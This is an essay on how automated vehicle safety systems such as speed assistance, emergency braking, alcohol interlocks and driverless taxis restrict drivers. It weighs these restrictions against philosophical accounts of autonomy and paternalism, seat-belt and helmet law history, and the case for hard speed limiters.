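# Human autonomy and safety in automated systems: who should hold control

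## How machines restrict drivers and who can hold control

For most of the car's history, the driver made nearly every decision on the road. Some taxis now have no driver, and many other cars have equipment that checks some of the driver's decisions, such as cameras that read speed limit signs, radar that measures the gap ahead, and sensors that test the driver's breath or track their eyes. Depending on the device, the car may show a message on the dashboard, stiffen the accelerator pedal, brake suddenly or prevent the engine from starting.

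Supporters defend this equipment on safety grounds, while critics worry about the driver's autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to govern their own life by values and reasons they accept. Much of the practical dispute concerns who may override whom. A car overrides its driver when it brakes while the driver is accelerating, and the driver can override the car by pressing the accelerator hard enough to cancel the braking. Designers decide in advance which one prevails, within limits set by law.

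### A scale of restriction

If a driver in a European town is doing 60 km/h where the limit is 50, and another car is standing at a junction ahead, what happens next depends on the equipment.

At the mild end, the car shows the driver the speed limit and lets them decide what to do with it. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) reads the local limit and either warns the driver (advisory ISA) or holds the car to it (limiting ISA). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new vehicles in the European Union to have one or the other. Typically, a camera reads the signs, a digital map fills in limits the camera cannot see, and the system compares the limit with the car's speed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets out the technical details. It allows the system two seconds after the car passes a sign to work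 out the limit, and requires a question mark beside any displayed limit that is only assumed.

A warning takes more of the driver's attention, but the driver can ignore it. A light flashes within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit, and if the driver keeps speeding, a sound usually follows. It starts after six seconds if the car is barely over the limit, four at 20% over, and three at 30% over. The driver in the example is 20% over and covers about 67 metres in those four seconds, so someone already close to the junction may be through it before the sound starts. The sound must also stop within five seconds, because the European Commission wanted to limit annoyance.

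Drowsiness and distraction systems also work by warning, but they monitor the driver, and neither acts on the controls. A drowsiness system infers the driver's alertness from the vehicle's own signals, such as steering. A distraction system tracks the direction of the driver's gaze, since looking away from the road appears to be the most dangerous kind of distraction, according to a report published by the European Commission. *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, a guide from the supplier Seeing Machines, states that in Europe an alert must begin once the gaze has rested in a designated zone for six seconds at 20 km/h, or 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h.

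With pedal resistance, the accelerator pushes back against the driver's foot when the car exceeds the speed limit. European law still classes this as a warning, because the system doesn't change the engine power the driver sets and the extra force must end within 20 seconds. But the driver has to press harder to keep speeding while the resistance lasts.

With a soft limit, which the person can push past or switch off, the machine starts to change the vehicle's speed. Limiting ISA in Europe works this way. Within 1.5 seconds of the car exceeding the limit, the system begins to cut engine power, and in cars and vans it may also brake, until the speed settles at 50 or slightly below. A driver who wants to go 60 can press the accelerator harder. Manufacturers may not require the driver to floor the pedal, though drivers can choose that stricter setting. The restriction then stays suspended until,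 for instance, the car drops back to 50 or enters a zone with a lower limit. The driver can also switch the whole system off, but it comes back on at the next start. In its memorandum on the rule, the European Commission describes the driver as "always in full control of the driving speed". That is true of a driver who is determined to override the system, but otherwise the system holds the car to 50.

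Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent, responds to the standing car regardless of the speed limit. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, AEB applies the brakes if the driver has not and adds force if the driver has braked too weakly. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) requires the system to warn the driver, where it can, at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes, and then to command a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared. A proposed amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), keeps both figures. At 60 km/h, the car travels 13 metres during the warning and would need about 28 more to stop at that rate. In the 2020 regulation's test with a stationary car, a vehicle approaching at 40 km/h must avoid the collision, but one approaching at 60 km/h may still hit the car at 35 km/h.

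The driver can cancel the braking at any moment by steering, flooring the accelerator or even using the indicator. The assumption is that a driver who does any of these is aware of the emergency. AEB is therefore also a soft limit, but it leaves the driver very little time to override it.

A hard limit is a restriction that the person cannot override. Europe's heavy lorries have long had one, a governor that measures the vehicle's own speed and cuts power at a fixed maximum, commonly 90 km/h. The governor doesn't account for local limits, so a lorry could approach the same junction at 60 or 80 without triggering it. If a governor enforced the local limits that ISA reads, the driver in the example could brake, steer and turn off but could not exceed 50. EU law rules this out for ISA because drivers must remain able to exceed the speed that the system prompts.

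All of this happens while the vehicle is moving. A lockout acts earlier, by preventing a given person from starting or moving the vehicle. The established example is the alcohol interlock, which keeps a vehicle from starting until the driver passes a breath test. *Ignition Interlocks* (Mayer, 2019) explains the mechanism for US policymakers. The driver blows into a sensor, a small computer calculates the alcohol concentration, and the engine starts only if the result is below a set point, which in most states is 0.02 grams per decilitre. Early sensors reacted to substances other than alcohol, so manufacturers switched to fuel cells, which do not. After a failed test, the device stays locked for a short period and then accepts another sample, according to the Kansas Highway Patrol.

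Once the engine is running, however, only the driver can stop it, according to Wisconsin DOT, the state's transport department. The interlock asks for further samples during the trip, and the driver has several minutes to pull over and give one. If the driver fails or ignores the retest, the horn may sound and the lights flash until the driver gives a clean sample or turns off the ignition. The device presumably only gives a warning during the trip because an engine that cut out in traffic would be dangerous. It also restricts only the car it is fitted to, so the driver can still borrow another.

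The most restrictive vehicles have no driving controls for a person to use. A chart by the standards body SAE (2021) lists as an example the local driverless taxi, which may or may not have pedals and a steering wheel. Without them, nobody aboard can speed towards the junction. The vehicle's sensors monitor the road and its software sets the speed. The person can choose a destination, ask the car to stop if the company provides a way to do so, or decline the ride.

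### Who is driving

This scale measures how much a system restricts the driver, which can differ from how automated the car is. SAE's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5, leave out warnings because, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a warning performs none of the driving and does not change the driver's part in it. The 2018 edition excludes safety systems that intervene only for a moment on similar grounds. A thirty-year-old car with an alcohol interlock has no driving automation, but the interlock can still prevent its owner from starting it.

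The levels depend on who is driving. With driver assistance, the car may stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead at the same time, but the person is still driving, even with their feet off the pedals. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide on the website NewlyPossible, offers a simple test: anyone who has to pay attention is driving.

In automated driving with a person ready to take over, the system does all the driving for a stretch, such as in a traffic jam, and the person must resume driving when the system signals. The European Parliament and Council call a vehicle with such a system an "automated vehicle" and require equipment that checks whether the driver is in a position to take over. In an assisted car, by contrast, monitoring checks that the driver is watching the road now. A driverless vehicle needs no driver monitoring because no one on board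 has to supervise or take over.

### Who can hold control

The driver is the obvious holder of control, and a passenger in a driverless vehicle keeps a small part of the driver's role. The manufacturer holds control through design and keeps some after the sale, because map updates can reach a car over the air and intelligent speed assistance (ISA) acts on the speed limits in the map. A fleet operator replaces the owner-driver when a company runs driverless vehicles and can direct or stop them from a distance. It may employ remote supervisors who watch several vehicles and step in when one is stuck. The state has authority over all of these parties. Its regulators write the design rules, and its police and courts deal with individual drivers, for instance by ordering an alcohol interlock after a drink-driving conviction.

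Arguments about control often go wrong because the word covers four powers, and a party can hold any one of them without the others. The first is giving commands, such as "accelerate" or "take me to the station". The second is vetoing someone else's command. The third is setting limits in advance, and the fourth is switching the system off.

| | Gives commands | Can veto | Sets the limits in advance | Can switch the system off |
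|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting ISA (EU) | Driver | The system, until the driver pushes past | Road authority, lawmakers, manufacturer | Driver, until the next start |
| AEB (UN rule) | Driver, then the system in an emergency | Driver, by a deliberate action | Regulators, manufacturer | Driver, if the manufacturer fits a switch; two deliberate actions, at no more than 10 km/h |
| Alcohol interlock (US) | Driver | The device, before the engine starts | State law | Nobody in the car |
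| Driverless taxi | Passenger for the destination, software for the rest | Fleet operator or remote supervisor | Manufacturer, fleet operator, regulators | Fleet operator |

A change in one column can matter a good deal even when the person's title stays the same. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a United Nations working party endorsed standards under which an assisted car may begin a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, regards the change as risky. The person in the seat is still the driver and must still supervise, but the car can now initiate overtaking, and the driver can veto it only if they notice in time.

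Remote supervisors can also have a veto. A European Commission (2021) working draft of rules for driverless urban shuttles provided for situations in which a control centre approves a manoeuvre. The shuttle would wait for this approval, but staff at the centre would not steer it.

European law lets drivers turn off automatic emergency braking (AEB), while the American rule would forbid this except in narrow law enforcement cases, according to the trade publication SEMA News. The American rule sets a deadline of September 2029, but *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes carmakers as unsure whether it will take effect and in what form.

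### An overtaking system with three degrees of authority

Most of these devices have a fixed place on the scale. Gharib, Lollini and colleagues (2020), in *Governance & Autonomy*, propose one whose place changes from moment to moment. In their example, an assistance system in the car and roadside units that report oncoming traffic help a driver overtake on a two-lane road. How much authority the system has depends on whether the driver can see the road unaided and whether they can complete the manoeuvre safely.

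In clear conditions with a safe gap, the system has no authority and gives no assistance. On a sharp bend or in fog, the driver cannot see far enough but could still overtake safely with information from the roadside, so the system may monitor the driver and warn of danger. If the overtake is unsafe whatever the driver can see, the system may also take control by slowing the car, braking or preventing a lane change. The paper calls the driver's position in these three cases full, partial and limited autonomy respectively. This use of "autonomy" is much narrower than the philosophical one because it concerns the driver's freedom in a single manoeuvre.

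The system can intervene at each stage of a dangerous overtake. If it calculates that the driver has chosen too short a gap, it warns the driver, and it blocks the attempt if the driver goes ahead anyway. If an obstacle appears as the car pulls out, the system stops the acceleration and keeps the car in its lane. Once the car is alongside the slower vehicle, the system can still abandon the overtake and bring the car back behind that vehicle. The driver can return to the original lane in front of the slower vehicle only if the system allows it. If the space there is too small, the car stays in the oncoming lane while that lane is empty and drops back if it is not.

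Gharib and colleagues present a conceptual model and report no road trial. They argue for giving the system control because they assume it judges gaps better than drivers, who misread distance and speed or fail to see an oncoming vehicle until they have pulled out. That is plausible for many drivers on many roads. Where it is false, the harm from a mistaken block depends on when it happens. A block at the start of overtaking leaves the driver behind a slow lorry for a few minutes, but a block at the end keeps the car on the wrong side of the road. The design gives the driver no way to override the system, whereas the United Nations regulation lets drivers override AEB.

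The model is also vague about where the system's authority comes from. The driver gives commands and the system can veto them, within limits that the paper calls governance rules and attributes to the network of cars, drivers and roadside units as a whole. But a manufacturer, a road authority or a legislature has to write those rules, and each would answer to different people for them. Engineering alone cannot settle when a vehicle may overrule the person in it, or who decides that it may.

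## Autonomy and paternalism

A car that brakes while its driver is accelerating takes control away from the driver. It may also reduce the driver's autonomy, depending on what the driver was trying to do and why. The difference between control and autonomy matters because respect for autonomy is the usual objection to paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice without their consent and for their own good.

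### What autonomy requires

John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into two families. Competency conditions concern abilities such as rational thought and self-control, while authenticity conditions require that a person's desires and values be in some sense their own. A driver too drunk to judge a gap in the traffic lacks competency. A courier who speeds because an employer lied about the penalty for lateness may be competent, but is acting on a motive the employer created.

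Harry Frankfurt gave the most influential account of authenticity. He distinguished having a desire from wanting that desire to determine what you do. A driver stuck behind a tractor may want to overtake on a bend but also wish that impatience did not govern their driving. Frankfurt called this second kind of wish a second-order volition. In his view, people act freely when they wholeheartedly want the desire they act on to prevail. He was writing about free will, but later philosophers applied his account to autonomy.

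Critics ask why the higher-order wish should have special authority. It may itself come from pressure or self-deception, and testing it against a still higher wish starts an infinite regress. They also find "identifying" with a desire ambiguous. If it means only admitting that a desire is one's own, addicts can identify with their addiction. If it means approving of the desire, the test is too strict, because people are responsible for plenty of traits they dislike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Gerald Dworkin, partly in response, stopped requiring identification and asked only that a person be able to ask whether they identify with a desire. Christman looks at the person's history, particularly how they came to have their desires.

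On any of these accounts, autonomy differs from having many options. A car that can do 250 km/h gives its owner more options than one that stops at 180, but an owner who would never use the extra speed doesn't govern their life any better by having it. Autonomy also differs from manual control. Someone who takes the train because they would rather read is acting on their own reasons, even though another person does all the driving. Finally, autonomy differs from getting what one wants at the moment. If the driver behind the tractor gives in and overtakes on the bend, they get what they want just then but, by Frankfurt's test, fail to govern themselves.

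Christman's entry separates basic autonomy, which most adults have, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains. Basic autonomy is enough to count against paternalism. If carmakers had to defer only to drivers with ideal autonomy, they might never have to defer to anyone.

### Driving decisions and the good life

In 2020, fourteen experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, which includes autonomy among its eight principles. The experts ask designers to protect people's capacity "to decide about their movements" and, more broadly, to set their own ends and pursue their own idea of a good life. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, argues that these two demands favour different kinds of vehicle.

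Systems that leave part of the driving to the person support autonomy in the sense of deciding how fast to go, when to overtake and how much room to leave a cyclist. Full automation better supports autonomy in the sense of pursuing a good life through mobility, because people whose disabilities keep them from driving would be poor candidates for sharing the driving with a machine, and nobody can sleep or work on a journey they have to supervise. In *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023) identify a further sense of autonomy in the experts' report, people's power to influence transport policy. They warn that if luxury carmakers and technology companies lead the development, these companies may design for wealthy, able-bodied drivers, and everyone else may never get the promised benefits.

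The two demands do conflict, but the conflict looks larger than it is if every movement of the wheel counts as an exercise of autonomy. Few people have values that bear on when to brake for a roundabout. Santoni de Sio and Fossa reply that driving style expresses moral attitudes, such as care for pedestrians or the environment, and this is a good reply for some decisions. A passenger who believes that cars should give cyclists plenty of room has a stake in how the vehicle passes them. The company could let passengers set such preferences in a menu, though the two philosophers doubt that this indirect control would be enough. They also set out the case for letting a public authority decide whom a vehicle should hit when it cannot avoid a crash, which is that individual settings would distribute harm among people who had no say in them.

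Route planning involves both demands. In an ordinary car, the navigation system suggests a route and the driver can reject it by turning the wheel. A driverless vehicle both chooses the route and drives it. This helps passengers a good deal, since they can reach an unfamiliar hospital without fear of a wrong turn, and the software has information about closed roads and traffic jams that they lack. If they only want to arrive quickly, the software does this better than they could.

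But a programmer decided what counts as the best route, and the passenger may care about something else. Fossa mentions people who avoid certain roads to protect their privacy. A company could also send its vehicles past shops that pay for the exposure, and passengers who did not know would be serving the company's ends. Settings would solve part of the problem by letting passengers rule out monitored streets or sponsored detours in advance, but preferences change with circumstances. Someone who never wants to pass through a district at night may want to on the way to an emergency ward. And if all passengers fix their own routes, a city loses some of its power to spread traffic across its roads, which slows everyone down.

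### Inputs, intentions and settled values

When a car overrides a command, it always blocks a physical input, such as pressing a pedal or turning a key. It may also block the person's intention (what they were trying to do) or a settled value (something they care about over time and would stand by on reflection). People who complain that a machine has overridden them rarely say which of these it blocked.

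A driver parking outside a shop means to brake but presses the accelerator. A device that cuts the power overrides the driver's input but serves their intention. Even John Stuart Mill, a prominent opponent of paternalism, accepts in *On Liberty* (1859) that a bystander may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, Mill assumes that the man does not know the bridge is unsafe and does not want to fall into the river. Similarly, the driver does not know they are pressing the wrong pedal and does not want to hit the shop window. But if the driver meant to accelerate, perhaps to get clear of a level crossing, the same device would block a serious intention.

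The drunk driver who installed an alcohol interlock while sober is a harder case. At midnight they deliberately turn the key to drive home, and the car will not start. The interlock blocks both the input and the intention, but it protects a value the driver held when they chose to install it. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, uses the example of Odysseus, who knew what the Sirens' song would do to him and told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. The crew may refuse that order even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that change is what he wanted to guard against. Such self-binding is hardly paternalism, because the person consented in advance.

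However, self-binding has authority only over the situations the person had in mind. Someone who fitted an interlock to stop themselves driving home from the pub may not have considered having to drive an injured child to hospital when no ambulance is available. They should also be able to have the device removed when sober, so that their earlier decision does not bind them permanently.

Some evidence suggests that drinkers want this kind of help. In Taiwan, *Car/Motorbike Drivers' Willingness to Use and to Pay for Alcohol Interlock* found that people whose drinking was riskier had a stronger preference for mandatory interlocks, perhaps because they expected the device to keep them in line. Most drunk drivers would accept one in exchange for the right to drive, but they would pay far less than it cost. However, *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* cites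 a review of 17 studies in which a median of only 13% of offenders actually took an interlock when offered one. Participation rose substantially when the alternative was jail or home confinement. An offender who accepts the device to stay out of jail has made a choice, but it is a poor example of people choosing to restrict themselves in advance because they expect to be tempted later.

A different problem arises when a sober, rested and well-informed driver decides to do 150 km/h on an empty motorway at night. If the driver is merely late, a hard speed limiter frustrates an intention and delays them by a few minutes. If driving fast is one of the things they live for, it also stops them acting on a settled value. The limiter restricts the driver's autonomy in both cases, so its defenders need a reason that outweighs this loss, most obviously the danger to other people. Dworkin rejects some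 philosophers' argument that forcing people to do what they would do if they were fully rational does not really oppose their will. He sees no gain in glossing over the real nature of the interference.

Automation may also increase autonomy without restricting anyone's choices. An older person whose eyesight no longer allows them to drive could use a driverless vehicle to visit friends, see a doctor or keep a job. Although they would have no manual control of the vehicle, they could live more of the life they have chosen. The extra options add to their autonomy because they serve goals the person already has. An older person who still drives safely and loves driving would be in a different position if someone stopped them from doing it.

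These cases also show how little information a car has about its driver. Sensors can measure how far the driver has pressed the pedal, but the car can only infer what the driver intends. It usually cannot determine the driver's settled values unless the driver has declared them beforehand, as the owner of an interlock does while sober.

### Mill, Feinberg and the machine as guardian

Mill's harm principle permits society to use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good alone. In Dworkin's reconstruction of the argument, restraint is an evil, so those who propose it bear the burden of proof. When conduct affects only the person concerned, its opponents cannot appeal to protecting others and must appeal to that person's own good. But compulsion either fails to promote that good or does more harm than it prevents, so the person's own good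 never justifies compulsion.

Mill's argument depends mainly on the claim about compulsion. He supports it by saying that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone else does and care more about them, and that when the public interferes, it usually does so wrongly and in the wrong place. Dworkin points out that such evidence can establish a presumption against paternalism but cannot rule out every case. For example, making someone wear a seat belt may be a lesser evil than letting them be thrown through the windscreen in a crash.

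Dworkin finds a second argument in Mill that doesn't depend on results. Mill writes that a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", and forcing people to act for their own good denies their standing as independent agents even when it works. But Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, since they would give up all their future liberty. Dworkin draws a narrow principle from this, that paternalism is legitimate when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person. This principle applies directly to road safety, because a severe brain injury can take away most of a person's ability to choose.

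Joel Feinberg's answer depends on how voluntary the choice is. Under what he called soft paternalism, others may step in when a person is not acting voluntarily or knowledgeably, or for long enough to find out whether they are. If the man at the bridge knows its condition and still wants to cross, they must let him go. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway, as Dworkin explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. These labels are unrelated to soft and hard limits. A soft paternalist can approve of an interlock that a drunk driver cannot override, because the driver is in no state to choose well. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, objects that Feinberg's position would sometimes oblige us to let people unintentionally kill or severely harm themselves. For example, a rider may freely leave the helmet at home without intending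 to suffer a head injury.

Philosophers writing about paternalism mostly had legislators, doctors and parents in mind. Spiekermann and Pallas (2006), in *Technology paternalism*, coined that term for cases in which people become subject to machines' actions, and they proposed giving people a general "right for the last word". Nova (2008), in *Technology paternalism, ubicomp and the role of exceptions*, picks out one of their examples, the car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt.

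The beeper is a weak example. Dworkin does not count measures that merely inform people as interference with their liberty, although a noise that continues until the driver gives in does more than inform. A beeper also has no motives, so if anybody is acting paternalistically, it is the legislators or engineers who decided that it should sound. But the idea captures something that older discussions missed. A driver can break a seat-belt law and risk the fine. A car that will not start until the belt is fastened, like many American cars of 1974, removes that option and cannot take the driver's reasons into account.

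Letting drivers override an automated safety system makes sense when they are informed and endanger nobody else. It makes no sense for drunk drivers who have an alcohol interlock, because they would use the override to undo their own precaution. Pedestrians also have no reason to accept that a driver heading for their crossing should have this right.

### Seat belts and helmets

Compulsory seat belts, which most people now regard as harmless common sense, were once bitterly controversial. *Paternalism in Historical Context* (Weston, 2023) traces the debate in Britain. In 1962 Parliament gave ministers the power to make motorcycle helmets compulsory, with little fuss, and they used it in 1973. Manufacturers had been fitting front seat belts to new cars since 1965, but only about 30% of drivers wore them by the early 1970s. It took ten attempts between 1973 and 1981 to pass a law requiring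 drivers to wear them, which came into force in 1983. Weston attributes the difference partly to the political mood of the 1970s and partly to the fact that most members of Parliament travelled by car while few rode motorcycles.

Supporters of mandatory seat belts often argued that people who went without them were not really choosing to. This argument from impaired judgement assumes that others may correct a choice that rests on ignorance, forgetfulness or a failure to take a risk seriously, and that going unbelted is usually such a choice. Dworkin, using himself as an example, admits that he neglects to fasten his belt although he has made roughly the same calculation as everybody else, and he blames weakness of will. Forcing him to buckle up would not impose a value he does not hold. Conly's *Against Autonomy* goes much further, arguing that people's decisions so often defeat their own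 goals that government should in many cases stop them from acting on those decisions.

The best objection is that some people know the figures and still think the risk is too small to justify the nuisance of wearing a seat belt. Dworkin thinks that such people, if they have ordinary plans and commitments, are weighing the two irrationally and would admit it after a crash. He may be right, but he is now correcting their values rather than a mistake of fact, and he concedes that we are more reluctant to allow that. The helmet debate shows why. Members of Parliament described motorcyclists as children in need of a parent, though riders had to be at least 16. Sikhs who wore turbans as part of their religious practice were among those who protested. The law had ignored a settled value of theirs, and it took them three years to win an exemption.

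A second defence holds that interference is acceptable if the people concerned later endorse it, and that people do come to endorse seat belts. Dworkin compares this to parents' bet that their children will one day see the point of the rules. The American record seems to support the prediction. *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2019) reports that only one person in five consistently wore a seat belt before the laws, and that in some states almost half the population opposed making belts compulsory. Within a few years, wearing one was normal and widely approved of.

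But a law can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. People get used to things, and a government good enough at indoctrination could also win their approval. Christman's attention to personal history helps with this problem, because approval counts for more when people reach it by seeing what seat belts do in crashes than when they have merely stopped noticing the belt. The majority's approval also can't substitute for the approval of people who still object. Fred Hill, a British motorcyclist, was fined many times for riding without a helmet and refused on principle to pay.

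Some philosophers avoid this difficulty by appealing to agreement before the interference. We know that we discount future benefits, so we might reasonably agree in advance to a rule that forces us to wear seat belts, as a kind of insurance against ourselves. This agreement is hypothetical, however, whereas Odysseus actually ordered his crew to tie him up. Dworkin acknowledges that an argument about what rational people would accept may really be an argument about values.

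The most common reply in Parliament to the charge of paternalism was that not wearing a seat belt also affects other people. On this argument, the state may prevent harm to others, and the burden that unbelted people place on hospitals, rescue workers and their own families counts as such harm. Speakers put the annual cost at £115 million in 1973, £40 million a year later and about £100 million by the end of the decade. These differences suggest that nobody knew the figure very precisely.

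Opponents disputed that imposing a cost on others amounts to harming them. Almost any choice costs somebody something, and Enoch Powell, a Conservative and one of the law's fiercest critics, said that by this reasoning Parliament could create offences in every part of life. The usual examples were mountaineering and overeating. Another Conservative, Nicholas Ridley, found the argument repulsive because the National Health Service exists to share such costs. The article *Harm and Helmets* also argues that social costs do not justify these laws, and that a justification should appeal to goods people affirm on their own terms. Even if the costs count, they might only justify charging people for them. Insurers were already paying less to injured people who had not worn a belt.

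I would be a mistake to put every effect on others into this category, however.

An unbelted passenger in the back seat can crush the person in front, which is the kind of physical injury to others that Mill had in mind.

Defenders of seat belt laws eventually prevailed by conceding that the laws restrict liberty but arguing that the restriction is small. Fastening a belt takes a moment, does not affect the driving, and greatly reduces a serious risk. If a large gain in safety can outweigh a small loss of liberty, the law is acceptable. Weston reports that *The Lancet* called the belt "a mild restraint on individual liberty" and a very effective restraint on a body moving forward.

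The weak point of paternalistic rules is that officials may misjudge the burden they impose. *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law* reports that opponents of the law cited the pleasure of riding without a helmet, and an official who has never ridden a motorcycle is badly placed to judge how much that is worth. Dworkin suggests asking whether a rule stops an activity or only attaches a condition to it, and what part the activity plays in the person's life. By both tests, a seat belt law is easier to justify than a ban on mountaineering. He adds that the authorities must prove the danger and choose the least restrictive measure that works, even if it is expensive. For a car, that means trying a warning first, then a soft limit, then a hard one.

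With those conditions, the argument from a small burden seems to me the strongest of the four for seat belts.

 It gives much less support to a restriction that takes away something people build their lives around.

### Which restrictions are paternalistic

In his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin sets three conditions for paternalism: someone interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will be good for that person. He wonders whether "only" is too strict, since most laws have several purposes. A practical test for a restriction on drivers is whether it could still be justified without appealing to the driver's own safety.

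Most restrictions on drivers protect other people. A car that holds its driver to 50 km/h in a town protects people crossing the road. Automatic emergency braking protects people in the car ahead, and a device that catches a pedal error protects customers in a shop the car might otherwise hit. Drunk and drowsy drivers kill other people as well as themselves. In *Responsibility, Paternalism and Alcohol Interlocks*, Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist consider a Swedish proposal to put interlocks in all cars because policing, punishment and information campaigns have not been enough. They find that the charge of paternalism has only limited force against the proposal. Sober drivers, who are the majority, would have to take a breath test before every trip, but mainly to protect others.

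That leaves fairly few restrictions that are largely paternalistic. They include helmet rules, seat-belt rules for people travelling alone, speed caps on a private track with nobody else on it, and a driverless taxi company's refusal to take passengers to a neighbourhood it thinks too dangerous for them. Stopping a fast driver to protect passengers who knowingly accepted the ride is a mixed case. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism because it restricts one person to protect others who have consented to the risk, and he suggests that it may need stronger reasons than ordinary paternalism.

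Speed limiters protect other people as well as the driver, so a driver who objects to one as "nannying" is usually making the wrong objection. The driver may still have good reasons to object, for instance that the danger to others on that road is slight or that the device often misreads the limit.

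## Speed limiters and harm to others

A driver who does 70 km/h through a town where the limit is 50 gets home a little sooner, while people crossing the road share the danger and gain nothing. A limiting ISA system that the driver could not override could prevent this. The driver would still steer, brake, overtake and choose any speed up to the limit. Few restrictions take away so little lawful freedom, which makes the speed limiter the clearest case for a hard limit.

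### The risk that speeding imposes

The philosopher Jilles Smids argues that the law should require ISA in every car, both the kind that warns drivers and the kind that limits their speed. Drivers often speed, which exposes other road users to an unacceptable risk of harm. Speeding is an offence because of that risk. Smids reasons that if the risk justifies punishing drivers after they speed, it also justifies a device that prevents them from speeding.

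About a quarter of traffic victims are pedestrians or cyclists, who hardly endanger anybody, and people who can't afford a car bear the risk without getting the freedom. This weakens the argument that everyone on the road runs these risks and gets the same freedom in return. A single trip at 60 in a 50 zone almost never hurts anyone, but Smids is concerned with the practice of driving, in which millions of people each add a small risk. The law treats drink-driving in the same way, although most drunk drivers get home without hitting anybody.

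Most objections to speed limiters concern the move from punishing speeding to preventing it. A fine comes after the event, so a driver who had a good reason to speed can explain it to a police officer or a court. A hard limit spares the victim an injury and the driver a fine, but it also stops drivers who have a good reason to speed.

### Four conditions for restricting a product

In 2023, two ethicists put the case in a more general form. Their Principle of Required Prohibition applies to any product that people use illegally in ways that harm others. The state ought to regulate the product's design if four conditions hold:

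1. Regulation can significantly reduce the harm that users illegally do to others, without causing comparable harm in other ways.
2. The use in question ought to be illegal.
3. Regulation leaves every significant lawful use possible.
4. No other feasible measure would prevent the harm more efficiently.

The ethicists stress that the principle requires people to accept very little. It doesn't cover harm that users do to themselves, so someone who rejects all paternalism can still agree to it. It also doesn't imply a ban on wine or cigarettes, because a ban would end lawful uses that people value.

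Nearly everybody agrees that some speeding ought to be illegal. The ethicists add that their argument works with whatever limits the reader thinks right, but a real limiter enforces the limits that a road authority has set. If a wide, empty road has a limit of 50 and ought to have one of 70, a driver doing 65 is breaking a law that should not exist, and the condition fails for that road. Authorities would therefore have to review their limits before making them impossible to exceed. This objection does not justify driving at 65 past a school.

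A hard limit also leaves nearly every lawful use of a car intact. The ethicists exempt police cars, ambulances and fire engines. A limiter that works from a map of public roads need not interfere with racing on a private track, which is lawful. That leaves drivers whose car has misread the limit and drivers whom the law would excuse for speeding in an emergency.

The ethicists defend the principle by imagining a small, cheap computer for assault rifles, the Limiting Targets Assistant. It blocks the rifle when the owner aims at an innocent person but lets the owner shoot a murderous attacker. Once such rifles exist, they argue, the state should ban ordinary ones. An owner who enjoys having the extra capability but would never use it has a weak complaint when other people's lives are at stake. The ethicists see no important difference between an ordinary rifle and a car that can do 100 in a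 town.

Speeding is much less likely to kill someone than shooting at them. The ethicists reply that we would still want the computer if bystanders wore bulletproof clothing, and that drivers speed far more often than rifle owners shoot at people. That seems right, but the comparison has another weakness. The imaginary computer never mistakes an attacker for an innocent person, and it allows for self-defence. A speed limiter sometimes applies the wrong limit, and it can't distinguish a driver fleeing a wildfire from one who is merely late. A mistaken block usually delays the driver by only a few minutes, whereas a rifle that fails in front of an attacker may get its owner killed. Even so, the rifle example mainly supports a limiter with accurate data and some provision for emergencies.

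### What the models predicted

The ethicists write that hard limits in all vehicles would cut fatal accidents by 25 to 50%, a range they attribute to experimental trials and field tests. They calculate that this would save 7,500 to 15,000 lives a year in the European Union, assuming 30,000 road deaths a year. Road deaths have since fallen to about 20,000 a year, which would lower the estimate to 5,000 to 10,000 lives.

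The percentages are also modelled rather than measured. They appear to come from work such as Carsten and Tate's *Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (2005), which predicted the effects of ISA from British accident records. Carsten and Tate assumed that each 1 km/h reduction in average speed prevents 3% of injury accidents. For a hard limit, they added a further reduction in accidents because traffic flows more smoothly when nobody is going much faster than everyone else.

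The estimate for deaths is derived from the estimate for injuries, using a formula in which injury accidents vary with the square of speed and fatal accidents with its fourth power. Under this formula, a 10% fall in speed would reduce injury accidents to 81% of their previous number (0.9²) and fatal accidents to 66% (0.9⁴).

The model predicted 18% fewer fatal accidents with advisory ISA, 37% fewer with a hard limit, and 59% fewer if the system could also lower the limit for fog, ice or an accident ahead. These are best estimates with wide margins of error. For injury accidents, the estimated reduction with a hard limit was 20%, with a range of 11 to 31%.

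Later writers have sometimes left out the details of these estimates. *Road Safety Benefits of Intelligent Speed Adaptation for Australia* (Wall, 2011) cites Carsten and Tate for a reduction in serious crashes of "up to 50 per cent". The nearest figure in their table of best estimates is a 48% reduction in fatal and serious accidents combined, for the system that adjusts speed limits to the weather. The estimate for the system with ordinary limits was 29%.

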